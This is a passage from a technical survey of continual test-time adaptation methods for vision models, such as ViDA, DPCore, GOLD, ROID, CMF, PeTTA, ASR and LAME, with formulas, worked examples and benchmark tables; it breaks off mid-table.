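$$U(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert p_i - \mu \rVert^2}$$

and the weights are

$$(\lambda_h, \lambda_l) = \begin{cases} (1+U,\ 1-U) & \text{if } U \ge 0.2 \\ (1-U,\ 1+U) & \text{if } U < 0.2 \end{cases}$$

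Suppose two predictions for an image are 90–10 and 50–50. The uncertainty is 0.28, so the high-rank adapter gets a weight of 1.28 and the low-rank adapter 0.72. If the predictions are 90–10 and 80–20, the uncertainty is 0.07 and the weights are 0.93 and 1.07.

This rule keeps the high-rank adapter's weight at 0.8 or above on images with low uncertainty, and at 1 when all the predictions agree. A clear-weather image therefore still gets at least 80% of the correction that the adapter learned in fog. No value of $U$ sets both adapters' weights to zero, so the weighting cannot return the network to its source behaviour.

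### Do the two adapters hold different knowledge?

Liu and colleagues compared the features of successive CIFAR-10-C corruptions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is lower when two distributions are more alike. The low-rank adapter gave lower divergence than the source model or the high-rank adapter. They also measured how far features lay from their class average. The high-rank adapter reduced this distance on almost every corruption, which they interpret as a better fit to the current domain.

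The low divergence is consistent with shared knowledge, although features that carry no information about the image would also have low divergence. The within-class spread is weaker evidence, because Press and colleagues found that Tent tightened clusters even while accuracy was falling.

The accuracy tests are more informative. With a vision transformer on the usual ImageNet-C stream, the average errors were:

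| Adapters | Error |
|---|---|
| None (source model) | 55.8% |
| One low-rank | 51.2% |
| One high-rank | 50.7% |
| Two high-rank | 48.9% |
| One of each, equal weights | 45.6% |
| One of each, weighted by uncertainty | 43.4% |
| One of each, weighting reversed | 46.3% |

A low-rank adapter combined with a high-rank one did better than two high-rank adapters, despite having about half as many parameters, so the improvement does not come from total capacity. The two high-rank adapters did slightly better on three of the first four corruptions but worse on all the later ones. Over ten rounds, a single high-rank adapter also started well and then deteriorated, while a single low-rank one stayed steady.

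These results show that the ranks behave differently, but not that they hold different kinds of knowledge. With fixed weights, the two adapters add up to a single linear map of rank at most 129, so one slightly wider adapter could represent the same function. Both are also trained on the same loss, and no term in it assigns shared knowledge to one and domain-specific knowledge to the other. A small adapter may keep working for longer simply because it has less capacity to fit wrong pseudo-labels.

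When Liu and colleagues varied the rank of the adapter's middle layer, error was highest at a rank of around 16 and fell in both directions. This is hard to explain by capacity alone, which would more naturally make error change steadily with rank or be lowest somewhere in the middle. Very small and large adapters therefore seem to help in different ways. Training each adapter in fog and using it at night would test the proposed division directly. The domain-specific adapter should then lose most of its benefit, while the shared one should keep it.

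Whatever the adapters hold, ViDA lasts well on real street scenes. Liu and colleagues ran ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow with a SegFormer, and also tried CoTTA with ViDA's learning rate. The scores are mIoU:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| CoTTA | 58.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| CoTTA, ViDA's learning rate | 61.8 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
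| ViDA | 61.1 | 61.6 | 61.6 |

The higher learning rate alone matched ViDA's gain in the first round but, unlike ViDA, did not keep it. However, EATA-C, which uses a Fisher penalty and no adapters, also averaged 61.6 in Tan and colleagues' test on these scenes, where the source model had the same scores. Separate adapters are therefore not the only way to get lasting gains on this stream.

Liu and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean source images. Their closest evidence is a test in which they adapted the transformer to the first ten ImageNet-C corruptions, then stopped adapting and tested it on the other five. ViDA's average error was 42.3%, compared with 49.9% for the source model and 48.0% for CoTTA. On the brightness corruption, which leaves images nearly clean, ViDA's error was 24.6% and the source model's was 26.4%. This suggests that ViDA kept most of its source knowledge. But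 the test used both adapters together, so it cannot show which one learned something general.

### Recognising a domain that returns

When a car returns to fog, a method could reuse what it learned the first time. *DPCore* (Zhang, Mehra and colleagues, 2024) stores this knowledge in prompts, which are short lists of trainable vectors that a vision transformer processes alongside the pieces of an image. The model's weights stay fixed, but unlike methods that adjust only the predictions, DPCore trains its prompts by gradient descent.

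Before deployment, DPCore records the mean $\mu^S$ and standard deviation $\sigma^S$ of the model's features on source images. Zhang and colleagues found that 300 unlabelled images were enough. For a target batch, DPCore trains a prompt $p$ to bring the batch's features close to those values:

$$d = \lVert \mu^S - \mu_t(p) \rVert + \lVert \sigma^S - \sigma_t(p) \rVert$$

It stores the finished prompt together with the mean and standard deviation that the batch had without a prompt. These statistics serve as a label for the domain, and DPCore does not need to keep any images. When a new batch arrives, it does the following:

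1. It computes the batch's statistics without a prompt and their distance $d_j$ from each stored set.
2. It mixes the stored prompts, giving prompt $j$ a weight $w_j$ proportional to $e^{-d_j/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest match dominates.
3. It checks how much the mixed prompt reduces the batch's distance from the source statistics.
4. If the reduction is large enough, it refines the mixed prompt with one training step, then moves each stored prompt towards the result in proportion to $w_j$.
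5. Otherwise, it treats the batch as a new domain, trains a prompt from scratch and stores it.

Suppose a batch is at distance 1 from the stored fog statistics and 3 from those for noise. With $\tau = 1$, the fog prompt gets 88% of the weight and the noise prompt 12%. If the mixture cuts the distance to the source from 10 to 4, DPCore treats the domain as familiar, but if the distance falls only to 9, it would probably start a new prompt. Prompts for dissimilar domains have weights close to zero, so updates barely overwrite them.

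Zhang and colleagues also tried prompts on domains other than the one they were trained on, similar to the test suggested above for ViDA's adapters. A prompt trained on Gaussian noise gave an error of 40.4% on shot noise, almost as low as the 39.9% from shot noise's own prompt. On low-contrast images, the same prompt raised the error from 91.4% to 95.7%. This is clearer evidence of domain-specific knowledge than the measurements in *ViDA*, and it suggests that knowledge can be more or less widely shared. On the usual stream, DPCore mostly grouped the corruptions by family (noise, blur, weather and digital damage).

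Zhang and colleagues also built an irregular stream, in which corruptions returned several times, for long or short stretches. With the same vision transformer, the average errors on ImageNet-C were:

| Method | Regular stream | Irregular stream |
|---|---|---|
| ViDA | 43.4% | 52.1% |
| DPCore | 39.9% | 42.1% |

On the irregular stream, ViDA lost most of its advantage over the source model, whose error on these corruptions is 55.8%. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons: the model sees each domain too briefly to train many parameters, later domains overwrite earlier ones, and knowledge from one domain can hurt performance in another. The scores do not show which of these causes was responsible. They also do not measure source accuracy, because they were computed online on target images.

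A theoretical analysis gives some support to the matching step by showing that a simplified DPCore assigns each batch to the right cluster, whatever the order or length of the stream, if the clusters are well separated. Batches may not separate this well outside corruption tests. DPCore assumes that every batch comes from one domain, so a batch that mixes fog and rain would have misleading statistics. A change in the classes present would also move the batch average, and DPCore could wrongly treat this as a new domain and train a prompt to undo it. This is the same error as re-centring on the average in the toy problem.

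ReservoirTTA (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) keeps a collection of adapted models instead of prompts. Lim and colleagues report how it performed when added to another adaptation method, over 20 passes through an ImageNet-C sequence. Accuracy rose from 31.5% on the first pass to 36.6% on the second, then stayed between 36.9% and 37.6%. In the same test, RoTTA's accuracy peaked at 21.9% on the seventh pass and fell to 13.0% by the last.

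This stability is expected from a collection of models, but almost all of the gain came from the second visit. RMT, which uses an averaged teacher and no such collection, improved for longer, with its source-free version rising from 27.6% to 39.8%. In this test, storing separate models therefore prevented decline but did not make the best use of repeated visits.

### Adapting only the directions that affect predictions

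Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Subspace*, approached the problem by asking which feature changes a model needs at all. Suppose a final classifier turns features $f$ into class scores $Wf$, with one row of $W$ for each class. To change the scores by $\Delta y$ with the smallest possible change in the features, the solution is

$$\Delta f^* = W^{+}\Delta y$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. This change always lies in the space spanned by the rows of $W$, which Lai and colleagues call the golden subspace. Any other change that gives the same scores adds a component $v$ with $Wv = 0$. That component makes the change larger without affecting the scores.

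For example, suppose each feature vector has three numbers and the two classes have weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Raising the first score by 2 requires adding (2, 0, 0). The third number never affects either score, so there is no reason to change it. With ten classes, at most ten directions affect the scores, however many features the network has.

Their method, GOLD, selects $r = 64$ directions as the columns of a matrix $V$ and learns one scaling number for each, in a list $S$:

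$$f' = f + V\,(S \odot V^{\top} f)$$

An entry of 0.2 in $S$ stretches the features by 20% along the corresponding direction, and $S = 0$ leaves them unchanged. GOLD also updates some batch-normalisation parameters, but it trained only 0.373% of the network in total in the CIFAR-100-C tests. One loss term pulls each image's features towards the nearest class average from the source data, so the developer must compute those averages before deployment.

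GOLD starts with the directions that matter most in $W$ and keeps revising them. For each confident prediction, it computes the gradient of the top class score with respect to the features. Because GOLD's classifier is linear, this gradient is just the weight vector of the predicted class. The revisions can therefore record only which classes the model has predicted confidently, although Lai and colleagues argue that the gradients bring target information into the subspace spanned by these directions. Revising the subspace lowered error modestly, from 14.64% to 14.12% on CIFAR-10-C and from 60.01% to 59.32% on ImageNet-C.

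The argument also does not explain why GOLD should forget less. Any change to the predictions, good or bad, can be made within the full golden subspace, so restricting adaptation to that subspace removes only changes that would not have affected the predictions. Any protection against forgetting more likely comes from having just 64 scaling numbers and from the pull towards the source averages. Lai and colleagues say that GOLD reduces forgetting, but do not report accuracy on source images after adaptation.

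GOLD performed well on the target data for its size. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, its error was 59.3%, compared with 62.7% for CoTTA, and on CIFAR-100-C it used about half as much memory as CoTTA. But its error on ImageNet-C rose to 97.3% with batches of only four images. On simulated street scenes where rain gradually set in, it scored 71.0 mIoU, slightly below the source model's 71.8.

Lai and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10-C stream ten times. GOLD's average error was 14.15%, compared with 16.21% for CoTTA and 17.24% for ViDA. Liu and colleagues had reported 15.8% for ViDA and 16.2% for CoTTA on a single pass with the same type of network, so which of the two ranks higher depends on who runs the test. *The Golden Subspace* gives results for both one and ten rounds for seven methods, and each method's two averages differ by about 0.2 points or less. Repeating this stream therefore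 caused little drift, and the methods learned little from it.

### Separate adapters for intact and damaged inputs

Some models combine several kinds of input, such as sound and video, and often only one deteriorates, as when fog affects a camera but not a microphone. In *Decoupling Stability and Plasticity for Multi-Modal Test-Time Adaptation*, He, Guo and Jin (2026) use this difference to decide which parameters to train. Their method, DASP, gives each input type a small "stable" adapter of rank 32 and a large "plastic" adapter of rank 768.

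To find the damaged input, DASP measures how strongly the features correlate with one another across a batch. If $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between features $i$ and $j$, and there are $D$ features, the redundancy score is

$$R = \frac{1}{D(D-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} C_{ij}^2$$

Suppose two features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. If corruption adds the same random amount, also with a variance of 1, to both, their correlation becomes 0.5 and the score rises from 0 to 0.25. DASP treats an input type as damaged if its score exceeds the lowest score among the input types by at least 0.05. He and colleagues chose this score because the model's confidence was misleading. In one of their datasets, the model stayed more confident about sound than video even when the sound was corrupted.

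The score cannot detect a constant added to a feature in every example, like the sensor drift in the toy problem, because this does not change any correlations. The rule also compares the input types only with each other, so if sound and video deteriorate equally, it flags neither.

DASP then uses the adapters as follows:

| Input type | Stable adapter | Plastic adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged | On, fixed | On, training |
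| Intact | On, training, with a penalty for departing from the source model's predictions | Off |

This separation is stricter than ViDA's. The large adapter switches off when an input looks intact, so what it learned from damaged video cannot affect clean video, provided the detection is correct. Only the stable adapter can then cause forgetting on clean video, and the penalty limits how far that adapter moves the predictions.

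He and colleagues tested each part of the method on short videos of 50 kinds of human action. They corrupted the video, the sound, or each in turn, without resetting the model between corruptions. The accuracies were:

| Version | Video corrupted | Sound corrupted | Alternating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 59.9% | 69.3% | 62.6% | 63.9% |
| DASP | 65.3% | 72.5% | 67.3% | 68.4% |
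| No stable adapter | 64.6% | 72.3% | 65.2% | 67.4% |
| No plastic adapter | 62.2% | 71.4% | 64.4% | 66.0% |
| No rule for choosing adapters | 54.3% | 71.5% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Rule reversed | 52.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 61.9% |

Reversing the rule lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on average and left the model less accurate than it was without adaptation. The reversed version has the same adapters as DASP, so their total capacity cannot explain the difference. Most of the drop occurred when the video was corrupted, in which case reversal presumably trained the large adapter on intact sound.

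But using no rule was almost as harmful as reversing it, while removing the large adapter did much less damage. This suggests that the rule helps mainly by keeping large, error-prone updates away from inputs that don't need them. As with ViDA, the results don't establish that the small adapter has learned general knowledge, since removing it made performance only one point worse.

He and colleagues measured source accuracy for two earlier methods, READ and TSA, and found that it fell further as the stream went on. They don't report source accuracy for DASP. The closest substitute is again accuracy on video with changed brightness, which came after ten other video corruptions. DASP scored 75.2% there, the same as the source model, while TSA scored 71.3% and READ 69.1%.

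## 2023 to 2026: returning to the source model by degrees

RDumb's full resets remove useful changes along with accumulated mistakes. Lim and colleagues measured the effect on the CCC-Hard streams, where the source model has about 1% accuracy. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, and the model then needed about 214 batches to recover. Several newer methods avoid such drops by moving the weights only part of the way back toward their source values, or by resetting only some layers.

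### ROID: a small step back after every update

In *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023) first tested how adapting to one corruption affects accuracy on others. They used Tent to adapt a ResNet-50 to 40,000 ImageNet-C images with a single corruption, then tested it on the other 10,000 images, both clean and with every corruption. A higher learning rate improved accuracy on the same corruption and similar ones, but reduced it on other corruptions and clean images. Fine-tuning with true labels also reduced accuracy on other corruptions, so wrong pseudo-labels can't be the only cause.

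Their method, ROID, trains only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. After every gradient step, it averages them with their source values:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights after the step and $\alpha$ is 0.99. Suppose every step pushes a weight by 0.001 in the same direction. The pull back grows with the distance, so the weight settles 0.099 away from its source value, which is 99 steps' worth, instead of drifting without limit. Random restoration with a probability of 0.01 gives the same average distance, but it returns one weight in 100 completely, while ROID returns every weight 1% of the way.

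Marsden and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ on the usual ImageNet-C stream, using a simplified version of ROID. The drift and half-life columns follow from the formula:

| $\alpha$ | Largest drift, in steps | Updates until half of a change is gone | Error, ResNet-50 | Error, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 7 | 63.0% | 55.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 69 | 56.1% | 47.0% |
| 0.9975 | 399 | 277 | 57.0% | 46.7% |
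| 0.99975 | 3,999 | 2,772 | 60.1% | 47.9% |

The last row has almost no averaging, because the whole stream takes only about 1,170 updates at a batch size of 64. Averaging therefore lowered the error by about four points for the ResNet and about one point for the transformer.

ROID needs no source data, only a copy of the source model's normalisation parameters, but it soon loses what it learned on earlier targets. Each corruption on this stream lasts about 79 updates, so about 45% of a change remains after one more corruption and 20% after two.

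Marsden and colleagues measured forgetting as Niu and colleagues had, by alternating corrupted images with the full set of clean ones. CoTTA's error on clean images rose after each corruption. EATA prevented most of this rise, and ROID did slightly better, nearly matching the source model. But as in the earlier test, the model kept adapting to the clean images, and the averaging alone would halve any earlier change 11 times over a whole clean test. The result is therefore weak evidence of ROID's accuracy on the first few clean batches.

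Besides averaging, ROID uses a loss that gives more weight to confident predictions of classes that the model has not been predicting often. On shuffled streams, this weighting accounted for most of the improvement, and averaging reduced the error only from 46.1% to 45.0%. When Marsden and colleagues sorted each domain's images by class, averaging cut the error from 60.4% to 46.7%. On streams that mixed the domains at random, averaging raised the error by half a percentage point.

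A final correction leaves the weights unchanged and multiplies each class's predicted probability by a smoothed estimate of that class's share of the batch. If one of 1,000 classes accounts for half the predictions in a batch of 64, its odds relative to a class absent from the predictions rise 17-fold. On the sorted streams, the correction reduced the error from 45.7% to 26.8%.

### Continual momentum filtering: an anchor that can move

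A fixed anchor also limits how far a model can adapt to a lasting change. In continual momentum filtering (CMF), Lee and Chang (2024), in *Continual Momentum Filtering on Parameter Space for Online Test-Time Adaptation*, let the anchor follow the adapted weights slowly. They based the rule on the Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. Here the adapted weights $\theta_t$ are the noisy measurement and the anchor $\mu_t$ is the estimate. After each gradient step, CMF does the following:

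1. It moves the anchor slightly towards the source model: $m_t = \alpha\mu_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\theta_0$.
2. It moves the anchor towards the adapted weights: $\mu_t = \beta_t m_t + (1-\beta_t)\theta_t$.
3. It moves the adapted weights towards the anchor: $\tilde\theta_t = \alpha\theta_t + (1-\alpha)\mu_t$.

The next gradient step starts from $\tilde\theta_t$. The filter calculates $\beta_t$ from its uncertainty about the anchor, $\Sigma_t$, which starts at zero:

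$$P_t = \alpha^2\Sigma_{t-1} + q, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{1-q}{P_t + 1 - q}, \qquad \Sigma_t = \beta_t P_t$$

With the usual settings of $\alpha = 0.99$ and $q = 0.005$, the anchor moves 0.5% of the way to the adapted weights in the first step, and this share grows to 6% in later steps. If $q$ is zero, the anchor stays equal to the source model and CMF reduces to ROID's averaging.

Under CMF, the same constant push of 0.001 makes the weight settle about 0.74 away from its source value, compared with 0.099 under ROID. Drift is still limited, but the limit is more than seven times as high. CMF also retains more of the updates made on earlier targets, including any mistakes in them.

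Lee and Chang found that the freer anchor helped only when the training signal was good enough. With a vision transformer and plain entropy minimisation, raising $q$ from 0 to 0.005 increased the average error from 56.0% to 57.8%. With ROID's weighted loss, the same change reduced it from 48.4% to 47.0%. On the usual ImageNet-C stream, the full CMF method had an error of 44.8%, compared with 45.0% for ROID. The gap was larger on ImageNet-D109, a set of objects in several visual styles, where CMF had an error of 43.4% and ROID 45.0%.

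CMF also worked on speech, reducing a speech recogniser's word error rate on recordings by volunteers from 33.4% to 29.6%. An earlier method, SUTA, achieved 30.3% when it restored the source model after every utterance. Without restoring it, SUTA had an error rate of 121% (the rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors).

### PeTTA: a stronger pull when the features drift

How strongly to pull the model back toward the source model probably depends on the data. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compares averaging factors for a teacher model on one ImageNet-C corruption at a time. A high factor, which makes the teacher change slowly, worked well on average, but the best value varied with the corruption and its severity.

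In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) proposed adjusting the pull as the model drifts. They first analysed collapse in a setting much like the one-threshold toy problem. Each input is a single number from one of two normal distributions, again called the lower and upper classes. The model estimates each class's mean and variance, and labels an input with the class under which it is more likely. At each step, it moves its estimate of the lower mean a fraction $a$ of the way towards the average of the inputs it has just labelled "lower".

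Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of those inputs that really belong to the upper class. Let $p$ be the lower class's true share of all inputs, $D$ the distance between the true means, and $d_t$ the distance from the estimated lower mean to the true upper mean. Hoang and colleagues proved that

$$d_t - d_{t-1} \le a\,p\left(D - \frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\varepsilon_t}\right)$$

The estimate therefore moves towards the upper class whenever $\varepsilon_t$ is greater than $1 - d_{t-1}/D$.

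Suppose the true means are 2 apart and the estimate starts in the right place. If 10% of the inputs labelled "lower" are wrong, the condition holds until $d$ has fallen to 1.8, and then the movement can stop, so a constant error rate does limited damage. But moving the lower mean also moves the boundary between the classes, so the model labels more upper-class inputs "lower" and the error rate $\varepsilon$ rises again. Collapse is complete when the model labels every input "lower", at which point $\varepsilon$ equals the upper class's share of all inputs. Hoang and colleagues set the error rate in their analysis by flipping labels, so the theorem describes what a rising error rate does to the model but does not prove that the rate must rise.

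A deployed model can't measure $\varepsilon$ without labels. Their method, PeTTA, measures how far the features of each predicted class have moved from their source averages. For class $y$, with a running average $\hat\mu_j$ of feature $j$ and a source mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$, the drift is

$$\gamma_y = 1 - \exp\left(-\sum_j \frac{(\hat\mu_j - \mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}\right)$$

If one feature shifts by half a standard deviation and the others stay the same, the drift score is 0.22. The score saturates quickly when many features shift together. A shift of a twentieth of a standard deviation in each of 2,048 features gives 0.99.

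As drift increases, PeTTA strengthens a penalty for moving away from the source weights and slows the updates of its averaged teacher. It needs the source weights and a small sample of unlabelled source images, from which it computes the feature averages. It keeps no record of earlier targets, so any adaptation the penalty undoes is lost. The drift score cannot distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, and Tent's successful updates also moved features away from the source model.

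Hoang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10-C corruptions 20 times. RoTTA's error rose until it exceeded the source model's, while PeTTA's stayed steady.

### Adaptive and Selective Reset: when to reset and how much

Lim and colleagues kept resets but let the model's predictions determine their timing and extent. Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), works on top of another adaptation method such as ROID. For each batch, it averages the class scores over all the images and converts the averages into probabilities $\hat p_c$. The concentration of the predictions is then

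$$C_t = \sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c$$

Concentration is the negative of the entropy, so it rises as the predictions narrow to fewer classes. With 1,000 classes, it is −6.91 if all classes are equally likely and −1.61 if five classes split the probability equally. On the hard CCC streams, higher concentration went with lower accuracy, and the correlation had a magnitude of 0.88.

Confident predictions, which drive collapse, have larger scores, so they influence an average of scores more than an average of probabilities. When Lim and colleagues averaged probabilities, accuracy on a hard stream fell to 0.69%.

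ASR compares each batch's concentration with a running average:

$$\bar C_t = m\,\bar C_{t-1} + (1-m)\,C_t$$

It resets part of the model as soon as $C_t$ exceeds the running average $\bar C_{t-1}$. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the average starts at −6.21, the value for an even split between 500 classes. This is high enough to prevent a reset while the model is still adapting, and the average returns to it after each reset. The momentum $m$ depends on how often the current model and the source model predict different classes. If their predictions differ on every image, $m$ is 1 and the average does not change.

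Comparing concentration with its recent values makes sense when the classes are unbalanced, because in a stream with few classes concentration is always high, but so is its running average. On a long ImageNet-C stream, ROID with ASR scored 49.1% with skewed classes and 49.5% with shuffled images.

The trigger can also reset a model that has not collapsed, because ordinary fluctuations can exceed the running average as it approaches recent values. Lim and colleagues found that making resets easier to trigger improved accuracy in one test, despite more false alarms. They argue that a batch with concentrated predictions gives a biased update even if the model has not collapsed.

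The size of the excess determines the share of layers to reset:

$$r_t = r_0 + \lambda\,(C_t - \bar C_{t-1})$$

up to a maximum of 1. For a ResNet-50, $r_0$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 20. If concentration exceeds the average by 0.01, ASR resets 70% of the layers, and an excess of 0.025 or more resets them all. It starts from the output end, because earlier research on wrong labels found that the damage begins there. The remaining layers keep what they learned from earlier targets.

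### Recovering useful changes after a reset

ASR also tries to recover useful changes in the layers it has reset. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda_F \sum_i \bar F_i\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2$$

ASR's penalty has the same form as EATA's but nearly the opposite purpose. EATA's penalty pulls weights towards the source model. In ASR, $\bar\theta_i$ is the average of a weight's past adapted values and $\bar F_i$ is its average Fisher information on target batches, so after a reset the penalty pulls important weights away from their source values and back towards that average.

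Between resets, ASR averages the values from all steps equally rather than favouring recent ones, because weights are most likely to be corrupted just before a reset. At each reset, it blends this average into a long-run average, which keeps 90% of its previous value. The strength $\lambda_F$ rises with the square of the disagreement between the current model and the source model.

### Results on long and repeated streams

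Lim and colleagues ran the methods on CCC and on 20 rounds of four ImageNet-C corruptions, with a ResNet-50. The accuracies were:

| Method | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard | Round 1 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| PeTTA | 36.9% | 22.6% | 6.0% | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| CMF | 49.3% | 40.6% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 39.4% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% | 35.3% | 38.0% |
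| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% | 35.6% | 35.8% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% | 35.7% | 43.0% |

The reported 44.12% gain on the hard streams is relative, comparing 22.2% accuracy with 15.4% for ROID with RDumb's resets. The absolute gain is 6.8 points, and the model still misclassifies nearly four images in five. ASR added 1.5 points to ROID's accuracy on the easy streams and 2.3 points on the medium ones.

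PeTTA never did worse than the source model, but it adapted much less than ROID. CMF did about as well as ROID on the easier streams and collapsed on the hard ones. This fits the calculation above, since a looser anchor lets more wrong updates accumulate.

Settings also matter most on the hard streams. Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings using 5% of a hard CCC stream, which may have favoured it there. They measured 0.8% for EATA on these streams, while Press and colleagues had reported 8.7%. Two methods beat ASR on the easy and medium streams but did worse on the hard ones. EATA with the collection of models from Vray and colleagues scored 51.5% on the easy streams and 42.0% on the medium ones, about a point more than ASR in each case, but only 7.6% on the hard ones, against ASR's 16.2%. With a vision transformer, REM beat ROID with ASR by more than four points on the easy and medium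 streams, but scored 11.0% on the hard ones, against 28.1% for ROID with ASR.

To find out which parts of ASR mattered, Lim and colleagues changed one at a time:

| Version | CCC, hard | Average of all three levels |
|---|---|---|
| ROID alone | 11.8% | 33.9% |
| With ASR | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Resets at the best fixed interval | 17.2% | 35.9% |
| Every reset covers all layers | 16.0% | 35.4% |
| Every reset covers the last half | 20.8% | 37.9% |
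| No recovery of earlier changes | 20.2% | 37.8% |

Timing and partial resets contributed the most. Always resetting the last half of the layers worked nearly as well as varying the share of layers reset. Much of the benefit therefore comes from not resetting the early layers. But partial resets are sensitive to timing. When they were done every 1,000 steps, an interval that suits RDumb's full resets, the average accuracy was only 7.7%.

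The recovery penalty had a larger effect when domains were repeated. In the 20th round of the repeated corruptions, accuracy was 43.0% with the penalty and 41.2% without it. Both were above ROID's 38.0%, which had hardly changed since the fifth round. ASR therefore retained something useful from earlier rounds.

Adding ASR to ROID raised the time for a batch of 64 images from 0.125 to 0.200 seconds on the same hardware, while adding RDumb's resets left it at 0.125 seconds. ASR's extra memory use was negligible, because ROID trains only about 53,000 of the network's parameters and ASR stores a few more numbers for each.

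### SloMo-Fast: two teachers with different speeds

Iftee, Hossain and colleagues (2025) object in *SloMo-Fast* that ASR erases knowledge at each reset, which they call "actively harmful" when domains return. The rise from 35.7% to 43.0% over 20 rounds is evidence against that claim, at least for the corruptions that Lim and colleagues repeated. Still, a method that separates quick adaptation from long-term memory might not need to choose what to erase.

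SloMo-Fast trains a student on pseudo-labels from two teachers. The fast teacher is a running average of the student's weights, as in CoTTA. The slow teacher learns by gradient descent, which updates only its batch-normalisation layers. Its training signal comes from prototypes, the average features for each class. The method computes these from target images alone, so it needs no source data.

For each class, SloMo-Fast stores a limited number of the fast teacher's features and averages them into a prototype, giving more weight to confident predictions. It stores a feature only if the prediction was confident and shuffling parts of the image or covering its centre lowers the prediction's probability enough. A large fall suggests that the model had relied on the object's shape. Iftee and colleagues also describe this as a test for stable predictions, but their formula selects the sensitive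 ones. The slow teacher learns to place its features close to the prototype of the same class and far from the others. Its loss also includes SHOT's entropy and diversity terms.

SloMo-Fast adds the outputs of the student and the slow teacher to make its final prediction. It keeps the source model's original weights and randomly restores some weights to them after each step. It retains information from earlier targets through the slow teacher's gradual changes and the stored features. When a class's store is full, a more confident feature replaces the least confident one. The method also removes the most confident feature at regular intervals to stop early examples from dominating.

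Iftee and colleagues assess methods by their forgetting ratio, which is the accumulated drop in performance on domains the model has seen before, and their adaptation rate, which is how quickly and steadily the model recovers when one of those domains returns. The forgetting ratio corresponds to the loss on earlier targets, $F_i$, defined at the start. It does not cover the loss on the source, so a method with a low ratio could still have made the model worse on clean images.

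SloMo-Fast's error averaged 34.7% across 11 kinds of stream and five datasets, which Iftee and colleagues report is at least 1.5% below earlier methods. Its prototypes can still absorb errors from pseudo-labels. If the fast teacher confidently labels foggy lorries as cars, their features enter the "car" prototype and the slow teacher learns the mistake too. *Overcoming Domain Knowledge Forgetting in Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Siamese Networks* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division between three linked networks. One adapts quickly, another combines knowledge across domains, and the third passes domain-specific knowledge from the first to the second.

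### DO-ALL: a small substitute for the source data

All these methods use the source weights, sometimes with feature averages, as a record of the source domain. *Distill Once, Adapt Life-Long* (2026) instead proposes keeping a miniature version of the source data, made by dataset distillation. This technique compresses a training set into a small number of synthetic examples from which a model can learn much of what it would from the full set. The method, DO-ALL, distills the source data once and uses the resulting examples as anchors during adaptation. It can be added to various existing methods without changing the underlying model, and it improved long-term stability on several datasets in the experiments. More anchors take more memory, so a developer can trade storage against accuracy.

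The anchors restore some of the protection that labelled source data gave before 2020. A penalty on the weights discourages any movement away from the source model, even when its predictions on source images would not change. If the developer kept some source examples, those predictions can be checked directly, but only on those examples. The anchors contain no information from earlier target data, so retaining what the model learned from fog or night images still depends on the adaptation method used with them.

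DO-ALL also requires someone with the full source data to prepare the anchors before deployment, so a developer who receives only a finished model cannot use it. *Distill Once, Adapt Life-Long* leaves open how to choose and update the anchors as the stream changes, and how well they work when a shift is abrupt or an attacker has corrupted the inputs.

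## 2022 to 2026: adapting predictions while every weight stays fixed

The methods described so far train on unlabelled inputs but limit the damage this can do. Other researchers argue that a deployed model's weights should not change at all. In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) built 12 test streams that differed in image quality, class proportions and order. They chose Tent's settings on one stream at a time, then used them on the others. In the worst case, Tent scored 66 points below the unadapted model.

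If the weights never change, the source model cannot forget anything. A developer can restore the original predictions by deleting whatever the adaptation method has stored. But the method can learn only what it can store outside the weights.

### LAME: similar images should get similar labels

Boudiaf and colleagues' method, LAME, corrects the predictions for one batch at a time. Let $q_i$ be the source model's class probabilities for image $i$, and $z_i$ the corrected ones. LAME minimises

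$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(z_i \,\|\, q_i) - \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, z_i^{\top} z_j$$

The first term is zero when the corrected probabilities equal the original ones and grows as they move apart. In the second, the affinity $w_{ij}$ is high when two images have similar features, so the loss falls when similar images get the same label. LAME finds a solution by repeating one update for every image $i$ and class $k$ until the values settle:

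$$z_{ik} \propto q_{ik}\, \exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij} z_{jk}\Big)$$

Suppose the model gives an image probabilities of 45% for "mug" and 55% for "bottle". Two other images in the batch each have an affinity of 1 with it and a 90% probability of "mug". If we ignore the image's affinity with itself, one update raises its probability of "mug" to 80%.

Boudiaf and colleagues chose each method's settings once, then tested it on seven new streams. The average accuracies were:

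| Network | Source model | Tent | LAME |
|---|---|---|---|
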